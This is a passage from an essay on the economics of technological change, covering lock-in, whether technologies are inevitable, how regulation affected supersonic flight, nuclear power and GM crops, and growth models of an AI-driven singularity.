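Arthur thought petrol engines had also won through a small early lead. They pulled ahead in North America between 1896 and 1898, when one or two petrol models were temporarily better than steam cars. Large manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol, and production on a bigger scale secured their lead. Arthur cites a 1970 NASA study that concluded a steam-powered car could weigh about as much as an ordinary one and cost no more in fuel. But this was an estimate for a car nobody had built, and Arthur himself advised caution about such claims.

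Historians can tell such a story about almost any successful technology, so evidence from many firms is more useful. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied about 3,400 firms and individual inventors with patents in car technology, covering 1986 to 2005. They separated "dirty" patents, for combustion engines, from "clean" ones, for electric, hybrid and hydrogen cars. The firms operated in different countries and so faced different fuel prices, which let the economists compare their responses.

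Firms that had worked mainly on combustion engines tended to keep inventing for them. Firms in places with a lot of dirty research also leaned towards dirty patents. But fuel prices could change what firms worked on. A 10% increase in the price of fuel was associated with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. The study allowed for lasting differences between firms, but it is difficult to separate the effect of a firm's history from the effect of whatever produced that history, such as customers who like powerful engines.

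Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, had already modelled how such habits could persist across a whole economy. In the model of the cotton industry, a new design cost the same however many came before it. Here, by contrast, researchers build on the existing technology in their own field, so each advance in the leading field starts from a higher level. The profit from clean research relative to dirty research is then roughly proportional to

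(A<sub>c</sub>/A<sub>d</sub>)<sup>(1−α)(σ−1)</sup>

Suppose a third of income goes to machines, the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty products is 3, and clean technology is half as productive as dirty technology. Clean research then earns about 40% as much as dirty research, so researchers all work on dirty technology and clean technology falls further behind.

A government can break this pattern by making clean research two and a half times as profitable. Clean technology then improves while dirty technology does not, and once clean technology has caught up, researchers keep working on it without the subsidy. A temporary subsidy can therefore change the direction of research permanently, much as a subsidy of 25 did in Arthur's market. The research subsidy may have to last for decades, though, because clean technology that improves by 2% a year takes 35 years to double its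 productivity and catch up.

History should matter least when σ is below 1. The exponent in the formula is then negative, so research is more profitable in the less advanced field. Lock-in is therefore mainly a problem among technologies that can replace each other, such as two kinds of engine.

Electric cars have made a comeback since the patent data ended. They made up more than a fifth of new cars sold worldwide in 2024, according to the International Energy Agency. Governments had subsidized them, as the model implies they should. Battery makers had also spent years improving lithium-ion cells for phones and laptops, and electric cars benefited from that experience. Arthur's model leaves out this second way of escaping lock-in, because in it a technology improves only when someone buys it.

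### The case for convergence

The electric car came back after about a century. Some writers believe that technology generally works like this, and that attempts to steer it change little except the timing. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it chooses, because physics and economic incentives determine the path. Fortune reported on the three writers' move from Epoch AI, a research organization that Besiroglu co-founded, to Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate jobs. They therefore have a commercial interest in concluding that automation is inevitable, though this does not make their evidence wrong.

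Much of the evidence consists of simultaneous inventions. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same process for smelting aluminium in 1886. Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone on the same day in 1876 that Elisha Gray's lawyer filed papers for an almost identical device. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both ran jet engines in the spring of 1937. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that such multiple discoveries were the rule in science, and that discoveries made only once needed explaining.

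These cases are good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable. If Bell had taken up another profession, people would still have had telephones, probably within a year or two. But Hall and Héroult worked on the same problem with the same body of chemistry, in countries where industry had begun to generate electricity cheaply. Their agreement is much better evidence of what one connected civilization was likely to find in 1886 than of what a civilization with other sciences and customs would have found. Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out devices that were possible but that nobody tried to make. *The structure of invention* (2007) warns against general rules because the process of invention varies so much between historical cases that no universal pattern is apparent.

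Societies that had no contact provide a better test. Barnett and colleagues compare the Aztecs with the Spaniards who arrived in Mexico in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separate development. Both peoples irrigated their fields, laid out cities in grids around public squares, wove cotton and had tax officials. Despite these remarkable similarities, the Spaniards had ocean-going ships, steel and guns that the Aztecs lacked. People in both places had invented or acquired the wheel, but it became important only in Spain. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico put wheels on small clay animals, but archaeologists have found no carts there, perhaps because the region had no large animals to pull them.

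The isolated regions that Kremer compared had diverged even more, and some Tasmanian techniques had disappeared altogether. Historians can't easily tell whether the smaller societies were on a different path or moving more slowly along the same one, as a believer in convergence could argue. Kremer's theory would support the convergence view, since in his theory the rate of invention depends on population. But the two cases can look the same for thousands of years, and there are only a handful of separate civilizations to compare.

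Printing is a similar case. Chinese craftsmen had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it did not transform publishing in China as it did in Europe. One likely reason is that printing Chinese takes thousands of different characters, whereas printing Latin script takes a few dozen letters. The same invention appeared twice, which supports the idea of convergence, but its effects depended heavily on a much older writing system.

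Barnett and his co-authors accept that countries have restrained some technologies. They argue that nuclear power declined in the United States because coal, gas and other sources of electricity made it easy to give up. In their view, people cannot give up technologies that offer a quick and overwhelming advantage and have no substitute, such as nuclear weapons. They consider human cloning too recent to be a counterexample, since it would give a country no competitive advantage for decades.

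This explanation makes their claim harder to test. If people abandon a technology, defenders of the claim can say afterwards that it had a substitute or that its benefits came too slowly. If people only delay it, defenders can say that it will still arrive. To test the claim fairly, someone would have to name the irreplaceable technologies in advance and say how long a delay must last to count as successful steering.

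The distinction is still useful because it fits the formula for clean and dirty research. History has the most influence over the choice between close substitutes, and inventors have a strong reason to work on a technology that nothing can replace. Electricity companies could still generate power without a promising reactor design, or without nuclear power at all.

### Designs and functions

In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, the innovation economist Matt Clancy asks what would happen if we reran the history of technology from some early point. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould had imagined doing this with the history of life and expected a completely different result. Clancy concludes that path dependence in technology is probably strong but limited. He argues that people can greatly affect the timing, order and details of inventions, but that the major kinds of technology tend to appear eventually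 in some form.

His case for path dependence starts from the number of possible technologies. New devices are often combinations of existing ones, and combinations multiply quickly. For example, the forty keys of a keyboard can be arranged in about 8 × 10<sup>47</sup> ways, so nobody could have tried more than a tiny fraction of them. Inventors explore such possibilities haphazardly, and the few ideas that gain an early lead, often by luck, attract more people and money.

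However, Clancy suggests that only a small part of this range may be useful, which would lead inventors to the same technologies. Inventors can also look ahead to some extent, unlike biological evolution. People can discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. A civilization that never invented the telegraph, for example, could still learn about electromagnetism from magnets, lightning or the chemistry of batteries.

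There must be a huge number of keyboard layouts on which a trained person could type about as fast as on QWERTY. If Sholes had chosen one of them, the top row of letters would be different today, but offices would have adopted typewriters at about the same time.

Path dependence may therefore determine which design wins without determining whether people ever achieve its function. The evidence is strongest for this limited influence. Historical choices can explain keyboard layouts, reactor types and the engines of twentieth-century cars, but none of these cases shows that an early choice prevented people from typing, generating electricity or driving. That is partly because somebody did achieve the function in each case, and historians have no comparable records of functions that nobody achieved.

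A singularity model depends on what a technology does rather than on its particular design. The growth equation applies whatever the technology consists of, and Good's argument doesn't depend on whether his machines use silicon chips. To rule out an intelligence explosion by appealing to path dependence, a sceptic would have to show that early choices could block every design that might do the job, which is far more than QWERTY-style lock-in does.

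The choice of design can still affect whether growth explodes, because some designs are easier to improve than others. If machines did all the research, diminishing returns might be weak enough for an explosion with one design but too strong with its rival. An industry locked into the rival would not reach a singularity, even though its machines improved themselves. But it would have a strong reason to look for a better design, and its machine researchers could help with the search.

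Lock-in might also delay the successor technologies that Kurzweil's argument depends on. A new kind of computing has to compete with chips that have had decades of investment, and it will usually lose at first even if it could eventually perform much better. But this obstacle should shrink when the established technology reaches the top of its S-curve, which is also when a successor is needed most. The established technology's lead then stops growing, and a rival with its own niche, as batteries had in phones, can catch up.

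Even if steering a technology only delays it, the delay can still be a problem for singularity models, because a feedback loop may depend on conditions that do not last. For example, the loop between population and ideas stopped speeding up growth when richer people began to have fewer children. If path dependence delays self-improving machines by fifty years, they may arrive in a world with fewer researchers, tighter rules or less money to invest, or in a richer world that can build them faster.

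## How far have regulation and public opposition stopped technologies?

Governments can hold back a technology much more directly than a rival technology's head start can, by banning it or making it expensive to build. The investor Peter Thiel thinks this explains why computers have improved so much faster than aircraft, power stations and medicines. In *Peter Thiel on Stagnation, Innovation, and What Not To Name Your Company*, an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, he said that "bits were unregulated and atoms were regulated". Business Insider quotes his example that starting a software company cost perhaps $100,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of getting a new drug approved.

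J. Storrs Hall makes a similar argument about energy in *Where Is My Flying Car?*. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, he blames "green fundamentalism" for excessive regulation that prevented the switch to nuclear power. Energy use then stopped growing, and most visible progress outside computing stopped too. The Roots of Progress reports that energy use had previously grown by about 7% a year, a trend Hall names after Henry Adams. Fifty more years at that rate would have multiplied energy use by about thirty.

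Besides a long list of rules, proving Thiel and Hall right requires evidence that the regulated technologies had room to improve, that customers were ready to pay for them, and that the technologies did better in countries with looser rules. It also requires evidence that the engineers and investors who stayed out of aircraft and reactors went into software rather than another physical industry.

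Many critics doubt that there was much room to improve. In *Where Is My Flying Car?*, a review of Hall's book, Seliger (2020) replies that flying is hard, uses a lot of energy and is catastrophic when done badly. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil regards the great leaps of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries as an anomaly and slower progress as normal, a view that Knowledge Problem's *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation* (2024) contrasts with Thiel's. Thiel, less certain than his slogan suggests, allows in The Harvard Salient's *Interview with Peter Thiel* that people may have run out of easy ideas, although he is more inclined to blame culture and regulation.

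### Supersonic passenger flight

In 1964 the FAA, the American aviation regulator, subjected Oklahoma City to eight sonic booms a day for six months to see whether people would get used to them. According to Popular Science's *Supersonic jets want a comeback. But can Americans stand the boom?*, the FAA received more than 12,000 calls, mostly complaints, and over 5,000 claims for damage. The share of residents who said they could live with the booms fell from 91% to 73% during the trial. Opponents of a planned American supersonic airliner used these results, economists doubted that the plane would pay for itself, and Congress stopped funding it in 1971. On 27 March 1973 the FAA banned civil supersonic flight over the United States.

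By then Concorde, the Anglo-French airliner, had already lost its most important customers. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy it at the end of January, and Hansard (1973) records a British minister regretting the decision in Parliament on 1 February, eight weeks before the ban. The ban could still have influenced the two airlines, because they could see it coming. AFP (1973) described it as long expected. Sixteen airlines had once held 74 options, according to Hansard (1976), but only nine led to firm orders, all from the two countries' state-owned airlines, British Airways and Air France.

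Concorde also used a lot of fuel. Acoustics Today (2015) gives about 16 passenger-miles per gallon, compared with 54 for the Douglas DC-10, an ordinary jet of the same period. The 3,450-mile flight from London to New York therefore took about 216 gallons per passenger on Concorde and 64 on a DC-10. The price of oil began to rise steeply a few months after the ban. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* reported that executives at the Australian airline Qantas doubted whether a full Concorde had the range to fly from Sydney to Singapore.

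The routes over water are the best test of demand, because the American ban left them open. The Adam Smith Institute's *Supersonic again* points out that airlines never needed permission to make sonic booms over the Atlantic, where London to New York is the most lucrative route. Even so, only 14 Concordes entered service, and Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs* reports that the two airlines paid far below the list price for some of them. The Soviet Union provides a second test, because its government could ignore complaints about noise. Aeroflot began flying passengers over land in the supersonic Tupolev Tu-144 in November 1977, but stopped after seven months and 55 passenger flights because the aircraft was unreliable and very expensive to run.

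Weak demand was therefore enough to prevent this generation of aircraft from spreading. The ban may have mattered more for the next generation. An airline with routes across America could have bought more aircraft, and more sales might have paid for a more fuel-efficient engine, though nobody can say how much more efficient.

The United States is now removing the ban. President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025, and a year later the FAA published a proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), to replace the speed limit with a noise limit. A boom's pressure at ground level could not exceed 0.11 pounds per square foot, about an eighteenth of Concorde's. Pilots can meet this limit by choosing a speed and altitude at which the atmosphere bends the shock wave back upwards before it reaches the ground. The start-up Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025. It works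 only at speeds slightly above the speed of sound, so flights over land would still be much slower than Concorde. Manufacturers also need a separate rule on noise at take-off and landing, and AIN (2026) reports that the FAA hopes to finish both rules by mid-2027.

Supersonic passenger travel has not yet returned, more than twenty years after Concorde retired. Boom has 130 orders and pre-orders for its own airliner, Overture, but no established company would build the engine. Rolls-Royce withdrew in 2022 and three other manufacturers declined, according to New Atlas' *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (2026). They decided while the ban still stood, so they may see a market without it differently. Boom first ran the core of its own engine in November 2026, and plans to use the same core in generators for data centres before using it in an aircraft. The head of United, one of Boom's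 main customers, says the aircraft will be late, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

### Nuclear power

Hall's argument depends much more on reactors than on aircraft. *Nuclear power and growth* (2021) reviews Jack Devanney's book *Why Nuclear Power Has Been a Flop* and reports that the cost of nuclear plants fell as builders gained experience until about 1970, then began to rise. The timing fits tighter regulation as a cause. In 1971 a federal court required regulators to examine the environmental effects of each plant, and over the next decade they issued many new safety requirements. Some came when a plant was half built, so builders had to tear out finished work.

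*Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Ted Nordhaus, 2016) compares the "overnight" costs, which leave out interest, of 349 reactors in seven countries. In 2010 dollars, American reactors begun around 1967 cost roughly $600 to $900 per kilowatt, and those begun in the early 1970s cost roughly $1,800 to $2,500. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Plants still unfinished then ended up costing far more, in the worst cases over $10,000 per kilowatt.

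Overnight costs exclude interest during construction, so they understate the cost of delay. If a company spends evenly over five years and borrows at 8%, interest adds about 23% to the cost. If the same work takes ten years, interest adds about 53%. A regulator or protester who only slows a project can therefore make it much more expensive.

In South Korea, by contrast, Lovering and her co-authors estimate that overnight costs fell by about half between the country's first reactor, begun in the early 1970s, and 2008. One state-owned utility repeatedly ordered the same few designs, often several reactors for one site, and the same contractors built them. The cost figures came from the Korean industry, and critics complained that nobody independent had checked them. In 2012 and 2013, investigators discovered that suppliers had forged safety certificates for parts in Korean plants, so some of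 the savings may have come from poor oversight. But the APR1400, the Korean industry's standard large reactor, passed the American regulator's design review in 2019, so written design standards can't explain the whole difference between the two countries.

Studies that divide the increase in American nuclear construction costs among its causes also find that safety rules account for only part of it. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) breaks plant costs down into components. Between 1976 and 1987, more than half of the increase came from "soft" costs, such as engineering and the supervision of workers, rather than from reactor hardware. The cost of the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, more than doubled from 1976 to 2017, and safety rules explained only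 part of that increase. In recent projects, workers accomplished as little as a thirteenth of the work per hour that the industry expected.

Devanney's supporters could fairly answer that supervisors spend much of their time producing records that regulators require, and that workers stand idle while they wait for an inspector. No accounting study can separate the two causes completely. Coal plants provide a rough check, since the same companies built them with similar workers. In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff found that the real cost of a kilowatt of capacity rose by 142% for nuclear plants and 68% for coal plants between 1971 and 1978. Part of the increase for coal also paid for compliance, through pollution controls. Komanoff's figures suggest that something specific to nuclear power caused a large part of its cost increase, and regulation is the most obvious candidate.

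Slower growth in demand ended the American building boom, however. Electricity consumption had grown by about 7% a year, and utilities had ordered reactors expecting this to continue. After the 1973 oil crisis, growth slowed sharply. Orders fell from more than two dozen in 1974 to a handful a year, well before Three Mile Island, and utilities eventually cancelled all 41 reactors they had ordered from 1974 to 1978. They also cancelled many coal plants. When companies needed new power stations again, high costs kept reactors out of the market, especially once natural gas became cheap.

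Other countries went ahead with nuclear power. France built more than fifty reactors and came to get about 70% of its electricity from them, and its costs rose much more slowly than American costs. China has built more than fifty since 2000. Hall's theory implies that these countries should have partly escaped stagnation, but cheap nuclear electricity did not give France flying cars or unusually fast growth. This is only moderate evidence against the theory, because France is a single country that trades with all the others.

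Governments have recently become friendlier to nuclear power. Belgium repealed its law on closing reactors in May 2025, and in the same month President Trump ordered the American regulator to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months. He also told it to reconsider the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk, and to complete its revised rules by November 2026. Faster licensing will test how much of the cost of reactors was due to regulation, but the results will take years. The two newest American reactors, at Vogtle in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024 at a total cost of more than $30 billion for about 2.2 million kilowatts of capacity. To build more cheaply, a company will need experienced workers and repeated orders for the same design, as well as a quick permit.

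### Genetically modified crops

American and European regulators made opposite choices about genetically modified crops in the late 1990s. American farmers began planting modified soybeans, maize and cotton widely in 1996, and these varieties now cover more than 90% of the country's land under each crop. The European Union stopped approving new modified crops from 1998 until 2004. The World Trade Organization ruled in 2006 that this delay had broken trade rules, but the ruling had little effect on what European farmers grew. Since 2015 member countries have been free to ban cultivation without showing that a crop is dangerous, and more than half have done so. European farmers grow only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

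Companies took their research elsewhere. Applications for field trials in the European Union fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. In 2012 the German chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, saying that most European consumers, farmers and politicians did not accept the technology.

BASF's explanation mentions customers as well as politicians, and several cases suggest that customers could stop a modified crop without help from regulators. From 1996, British supermarkets sold a clearly labelled purée made from modified tomatoes. It was cheaper than ordinary purée and sold well, until a public scare about modified food led the shops to withdraw it in 1999. In the United States, where the law was permissive, Monsanto gave up its herbicide-resistant wheat in 2004 because foreign buyers threatened to stop buying any American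 wheat. American farmers stopped growing modified potatoes after fast-food chains refused them. Modified cotton and animal feed met much less resistance, since people wear cotton rather than eat it and few shoppers ask what farm animals were fed. European livestock farmers import millions of tonnes of modified soy every year.

Public opinion and regulation are hard to separate here because each influenced the other. Frightened voters demanded strict rules, and those rules probably persuaded other people that there was something to fear.

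How much Europe lost by restricting genetically modified crops depends on the crop and the country. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Impacts of Genetically Modified Crops*, Klümper and Qaim (2014) combined 147 studies and found that modified varieties raised yields by 22% on average and cut the use of chemical pesticides by 37%. The gains were larger in poor countries, where farmers had fewer other ways to control pests. Danny Hakim's 2016 analysis for The New York Times found that yields in North America had not pulled ahead of those in western Europe. European farmers had good substitutes, including conventional breeding and pesticides, so they lost little by doing without the technology.

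Opposition did more harm where the substitutes were poor. In 2000, scientists announced Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A. They hoped it would prevent blindness and death among children who eat little but rice. The Philippines did not approve it for farmers to grow until 2021, and a court there revoked the approval in 2024.

Approval costs also influence which crops breeders modify. The consultancy Phillips McDougall surveyed large seed companies in 2011 and estimated that bringing a new modified trait to market cost about $136 million, including about $35 million for regulation. Suppose a company earns an extra $10 an acre each year from a trait. About two weeks' sales on 90 million acres of maize would cover the $35 million, but on 300,000 acres of lettuce it would take almost twelve years. A fixed approval cost therefore strengthens the market size effect and helps to explain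 why companies modified a few widely grown crops and neglected vegetables.

Gene editing has given genetically engineered crops a second chance in Europe. It changes a plant's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding genes from another species. The European Union's highest court ruled in 2018 that edited plants fell under the old rules for genetically modified organisms. In December 2025, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member governments agreed to treat edited plants much like ordinary varieties if they had only a limited number of edits that conventional breeding could also have produced. They excluded plants that tolerate herbicides or produce insecticides, the two traits on which American companies had built their business.

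### French firms with 49 employees

Studies of aircraft, reactors and crops can't rule out other causes, because historians can't observe the 1970s without the rules. French labour law provides something closer to an experiment. Once a company employs 50 people, it must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, form a health and safety committee, and take on various other duties. A company with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and perhaps not to invent anything that would make it grow.

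Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, looked for this effect in French companies' patents. They found that the share of innovative firms dipped sharply just below the threshold of 50 employees. Such a dip could have other causes, so they also examined how companies responded when demand rose in their export markets for reasons outside their control. Companies generally produced more inventions, as theories of the market size effect predict, but those just below the threshold responded much less.

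The economists then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. The rules acted like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduced innovation by 5.7%, equivalent to lowering the growth rate from 1.7% to 1.6% a year. Output would be about 5% lower after fifty years, a substantial loss but far smaller than the end of progress that Hall describes. The evidence at the threshold is strong, but the estimate for the whole economy is less certain because it depends on how the model assumes companies grow and compete.

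The rules reduced patents for minor improvements but had no measurable effect on the most original ones. Because crossing the threshold adds costs, a company has little interest in growing from 49 employees to 51, but it may still want to grow to 200. A larger share of the remaining inventions were labour-saving machines. Although the rules were not written for any particular technology, they therefore slowed technological change and altered its direction.

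French labour law is mild compared with a ban, and nobody passed it out of fear of an invention. The study is therefore better evidence about the steady burden of ordinary rules than about attempts by governments or protest movements to stop a technology. Aghion and colleagues also say, in a summary for a general audience, that the rules could still be worth having if people value job security highly enough.

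### Regulations that create markets

Rules can also encourage invention by forcing companies to buy something they would otherwise do without. Few drivers would pay extra for cleaner exhaust, because most of the benefit goes to other people. In 1970 the United States required car makers to cut the main pollutants by about 90% within a few years. The manufacturers said this was impossible, and the government gave them more time, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975.

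Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules could lead companies to discover improvements they had overlooked. The evidence supports a weaker version of this claim. In *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*, Jaffe and Palmer (1997) found that when an American industry's spending on pollution control rose by 10%, its research spending later rose by about 1.5%, but they did not find that it obtained more patents overall. Companies may have invented ways of complying at the expense of other inventions.

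The wording of a rule can determine what engineers improve. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003), David Popp studied the scrubbers that remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal plants. Before 1990, new American plants had to install scrubbers that removed a fixed share of the sulphur. Inventors made the scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at cleaning, since a plant gained nothing by exceeding the requirement. A 1990 law then gave plants tradable permits, so every tonne they didn't emit was worth money. After that, he found, new patents improved the share of sulphur removed.

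Studies of labour law are just as mixed. Aghion and colleagues cite research showing that protection against dismissal increased innovation in some American states, perhaps because employees worked harder on new ideas when the company could not fire them and keep the profits. They also cite a study of multinational companies in which such protection discouraged radical inventions but did not affect minor ones, the reverse of what Aghion and colleagues found. The effect of regulation on invention seems to depend on what each rule rewards.

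### Did inventors move into software?

Rules that slowed physical technologies did not necessarily make software advance. Nordhaus dates the rapid improvement of computing from about 1940, thirty years before the regulations that Hall blames. Each new generation of chips made more kinds of software worth writing, which would have attracted programmers even if reactors had been easy to license.

The drug industry provides more direct evidence on whether regulation drives researchers out of a field. It is one of the most heavily regulated industries, and Thiel used it as his example. Bloom and his co-authors found that drug research grew severalfold after 1970, even as its productivity fell. Stricter trials may account for part of that fall, but they did not drive researchers away, because sick people and their insurers were still willing to pay for drugs.

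Thiel's claim is more plausible for investors and founders of new companies. A small firm can't easily survive ten years of hearings, which it can avoid by writing software. No study has measured how many engineers or how much money moved from physical technologies to software because of regulation. Governments have since introduced rules for software too, on privacy and AI, which weakens his contrast between regulated physical technologies and unregulated software.

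### Technologies that people chose not to pursue

Historians usually study inventions that somebody made. AI Impacts, a research group, has tried to collect the missing cases in *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, a list of technologies that someone seemingly had a large incentive to pursue but did not. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* focuses on cases where people held back out of concern for others, for example because of ethical objections or risks to distant people. For each case, the researchers identify who could have pursued the technology, estimate what it would have been worth, and try to find out why nobody pursued it.

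*What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws lessons from three such investigations, into nuclear power, human challenge trials and geoengineering. In human challenge trials, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering means cooling the planet on purpose, for instance by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. AI Impacts estimates that geoengineering could be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century.

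That estimate is the value to the whole world, and no single government would receive all of it. A country with 3% of the world economy might still expect to gain $30 billion to $300 billion a year, but it would also have to deal with neighbours who blamed it for droughts and floods. Fear of such disputes is a selfish reason for holding back, so geoengineering may not be an example of people resisting a temptation for the sake of others.

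A more basic weakness of the collection is that the researchers went looking for restraint. They did not draw a random sample of tempting technologies and count how many were pursued, so the list shows that restraint happens but not how often. It also can't include technologies that nobody thought of. Some of its cases may turn out to be delays. AI Impacts says in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research on geoengineering, but in 2025 a British government agency committed about £57 million to such research, including small outdoor experiments. British researchers also ran a challenge trial for COVID-19 in 2021, though too late to speed up the first vaccines.

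AI Impacts distinguishes preventing an invention from preventing its spread. To develop a new technology, a country needs educated people, capital, the rule of law and some prospect of profit, and few countries have all of these. Copying is much easier once others have shown that a technology works and trained people to build it. If the few countries that could invent a technology all discourage it, they may delay it everywhere for a long time. European opposition to genetically modified crops didn't cause such a delay, because American companies had already developed them and farmers in Brazil and Argentina were glad to plant them.

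Regulation could therefore prevent a singularity only if it applied in every country able to build self-improving machines and started early enough to prevent the first success. The incentive to break such rules would also be far stronger than in any of these cases, because a country whose rivals had self-improving machines might find no substitute for the machines.

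## Can fast progress in one sector speed up the whole economy?

A rapidly improving technology begins as a small part of the economy, even if no government holds it back, and how much it raises total growth depends on how the rest of the economy responds. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* credits Kurzweil as the first public intellectual of his generation to predict that information technology would greatly increase economic activity. Since 2001, however, annual growth in American output has exceeded 3.5% only twice, in 2004 and in 2021, when the economy was rebounding from the pandemic.

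### The Baumol effect

Baumol developed his explanation of such results in the 1960s, after studying the performing arts with William Bowen. A half-hour quintet has always taken two and a half hours of musicians' time. Car factories need fewer hours of labor per car than they used to, so they can pay higher wages without raising prices. Orchestras have to raise wages too to keep their musicians, so concerts become more expensive relative to cars.

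Suppose an economy produces only information and handicrafts. Workers earn the same wage in both sectors, and prices follow costs. Output per worker rises by 50% a year in information and 1% a year in handicrafts. After ten years, information is 52 times cheaper relative to handicrafts than it was at the start. If σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two, spending on information relative to handicrafts changes by a factor of

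52<sup>σ−1</sup>

The table shows what happens if information starts with 5% of all spending.

| σ | Information's share of spending after 10 years | Growth of total consumption in year 1 | Growth in year 11 | Growth in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.7% | 2.8% | 1.3% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 2 | 73% | 3.5% | 37% | 50% |

When σ is 0.5, people end up using about seven times as much information per handicraft as before, but spend a much smaller share of their money on it. Total growth is roughly an average of growth in the two sectors, weighted by spending, so it falls towards the 1% growth rate of handicrafts. Nearly all workers also end up making handicrafts. When σ is 2, spending moves to information, and total consumption almost quadruples in ten years.

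Easy substitution by consumers can raise the whole economy's growth rate only to that of its fastest sector, here 50% a year, because an average can't be higher than its largest component. Nordhaus calls this case "Baumol's cost euphoria" and points out that it is not a singularity.

The speedup can also take a very long time. Nordhaus gives the example of computers, which made up about 2% of spending in 2000 and became about 10% cheaper each year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.25, their share would rise to 2.6% in a decade, which is almost exactly what happened. Total growth would rise by only 0.06 percentage points. If nothing else changed, computers would need about 155 years to reach half of all spending.

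To see which way spending moves in practice, he compared prices and spending in 89 categories of American consumption, using data that begin in 1929. Categories that became cheaper tended to lose a little of their share of spending. The combined results for all periods imply an elasticity of about 0.8. He estimates that the resulting shift in spending has slowed consumption growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

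For 1990 to 2013, the most recent period in his data, the elasticity is instead about 1.2, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out a value of one. The evidence from information technology is mixed. Prices of information equipment fell by about 21% a year relative to other goods and its share of spending rose, but video equipment also became much cheaper and its share fell. Spending on internet access grew very quickly, mainly because few people could buy it in 1990. Rising spending on a new product can therefore look like easy substitution when people are just buying something that did not exist before.

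### Information that helps to produce more information

Nordhaus calculates that businesses bought 77% of the information goods and services sold in the United States in 2002. Businesses use these to produce other things, including more information technology, so he also modelled information as an input to production.

In this model output is

Y = F(AK, L)

where K is information capital, A is its productivity and L is labour. A improves at a constant rate h. Nordhaus counts all other inputs, including energy and land, as part of labour. If α is capital's share of income and labour grows at rate n, output grows at the rate

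g<sub>Y</sub> = α(h + g<sub>K</sub>) + (1 − α)n

People save a fraction s of output and invest it in new capital, while a fraction δ of the existing capital wears out each year. The growth rate of capital, g<sub>K</sub>, is therefore sY/K − δ.

Long-run growth then depends on the elasticity of substitution between labour and information capital. If it is below one, capital's share of income shrinks towards zero as capital becomes abundant, and output eventually grows no faster than the workforce. If it is exactly one, capital's share stays at α and growth settles at n + αh/(1 − α). With a constant workforce (n = 0), h at 10% and α at one third, growth is 5% a year.

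If the elasticity is above one, capital's share rises towards 100%, and output becomes proportional to AK. Output per unit of capital, Y/K, then rises at rate h, and the growth formula becomes

g<sub>Y</sub> = h + sY/K − δ

Because Y/K keeps rising, the growth rate does too. Each machine produces more every year, and people invest part of what it produces in more machines. In the handicrafts example, workers made and consumed information, but it did not help them make more.

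This is a Type I explosion, in which output stays finite at every date. Nordhaus's simulation takes off after about 70 years. The following table uses its elasticity of 1.25, 10% rate of improvement and constant labour, and adds a saving rate of 20% and depreciation of 5%. At the start, capital earns a third of income and is worth three years' output.

| Year | Capital's share of income | Yearly growth of output |
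|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 4% |
| 20 | 46% | 7% |
| 40 | 63% | 14% |
| 60 | 82% | 32% |
| 70 | 91% | 60% |

Wages keep rising in this economy, even though workers' share of income shrinks towards zero. With an elasticity of 1.25 and a constant workforce, wages grow 80% as fast as output. In Nordhaus's simulation, wages are rising by 200% a year by year 80.

His result changes if machines can replace some workers completely. When unskilled labour is a perfect substitute for information capital, unskilled wages fall along with the price of that capital. He compares these workers to the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who were highly paid for adding several columns of figures at once until mechanical calculators arrived.

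One objection is that machines need energy and materials. Nordhaus replies that the energy required for a calculation has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion since ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. That answers the objection for calculation, but the energy required for steel, food and transport has not fallen nearly as much. If the economy needs those things in roughly fixed proportions, the elasticity of substitution between information and everything else is low, and growth does not take off.

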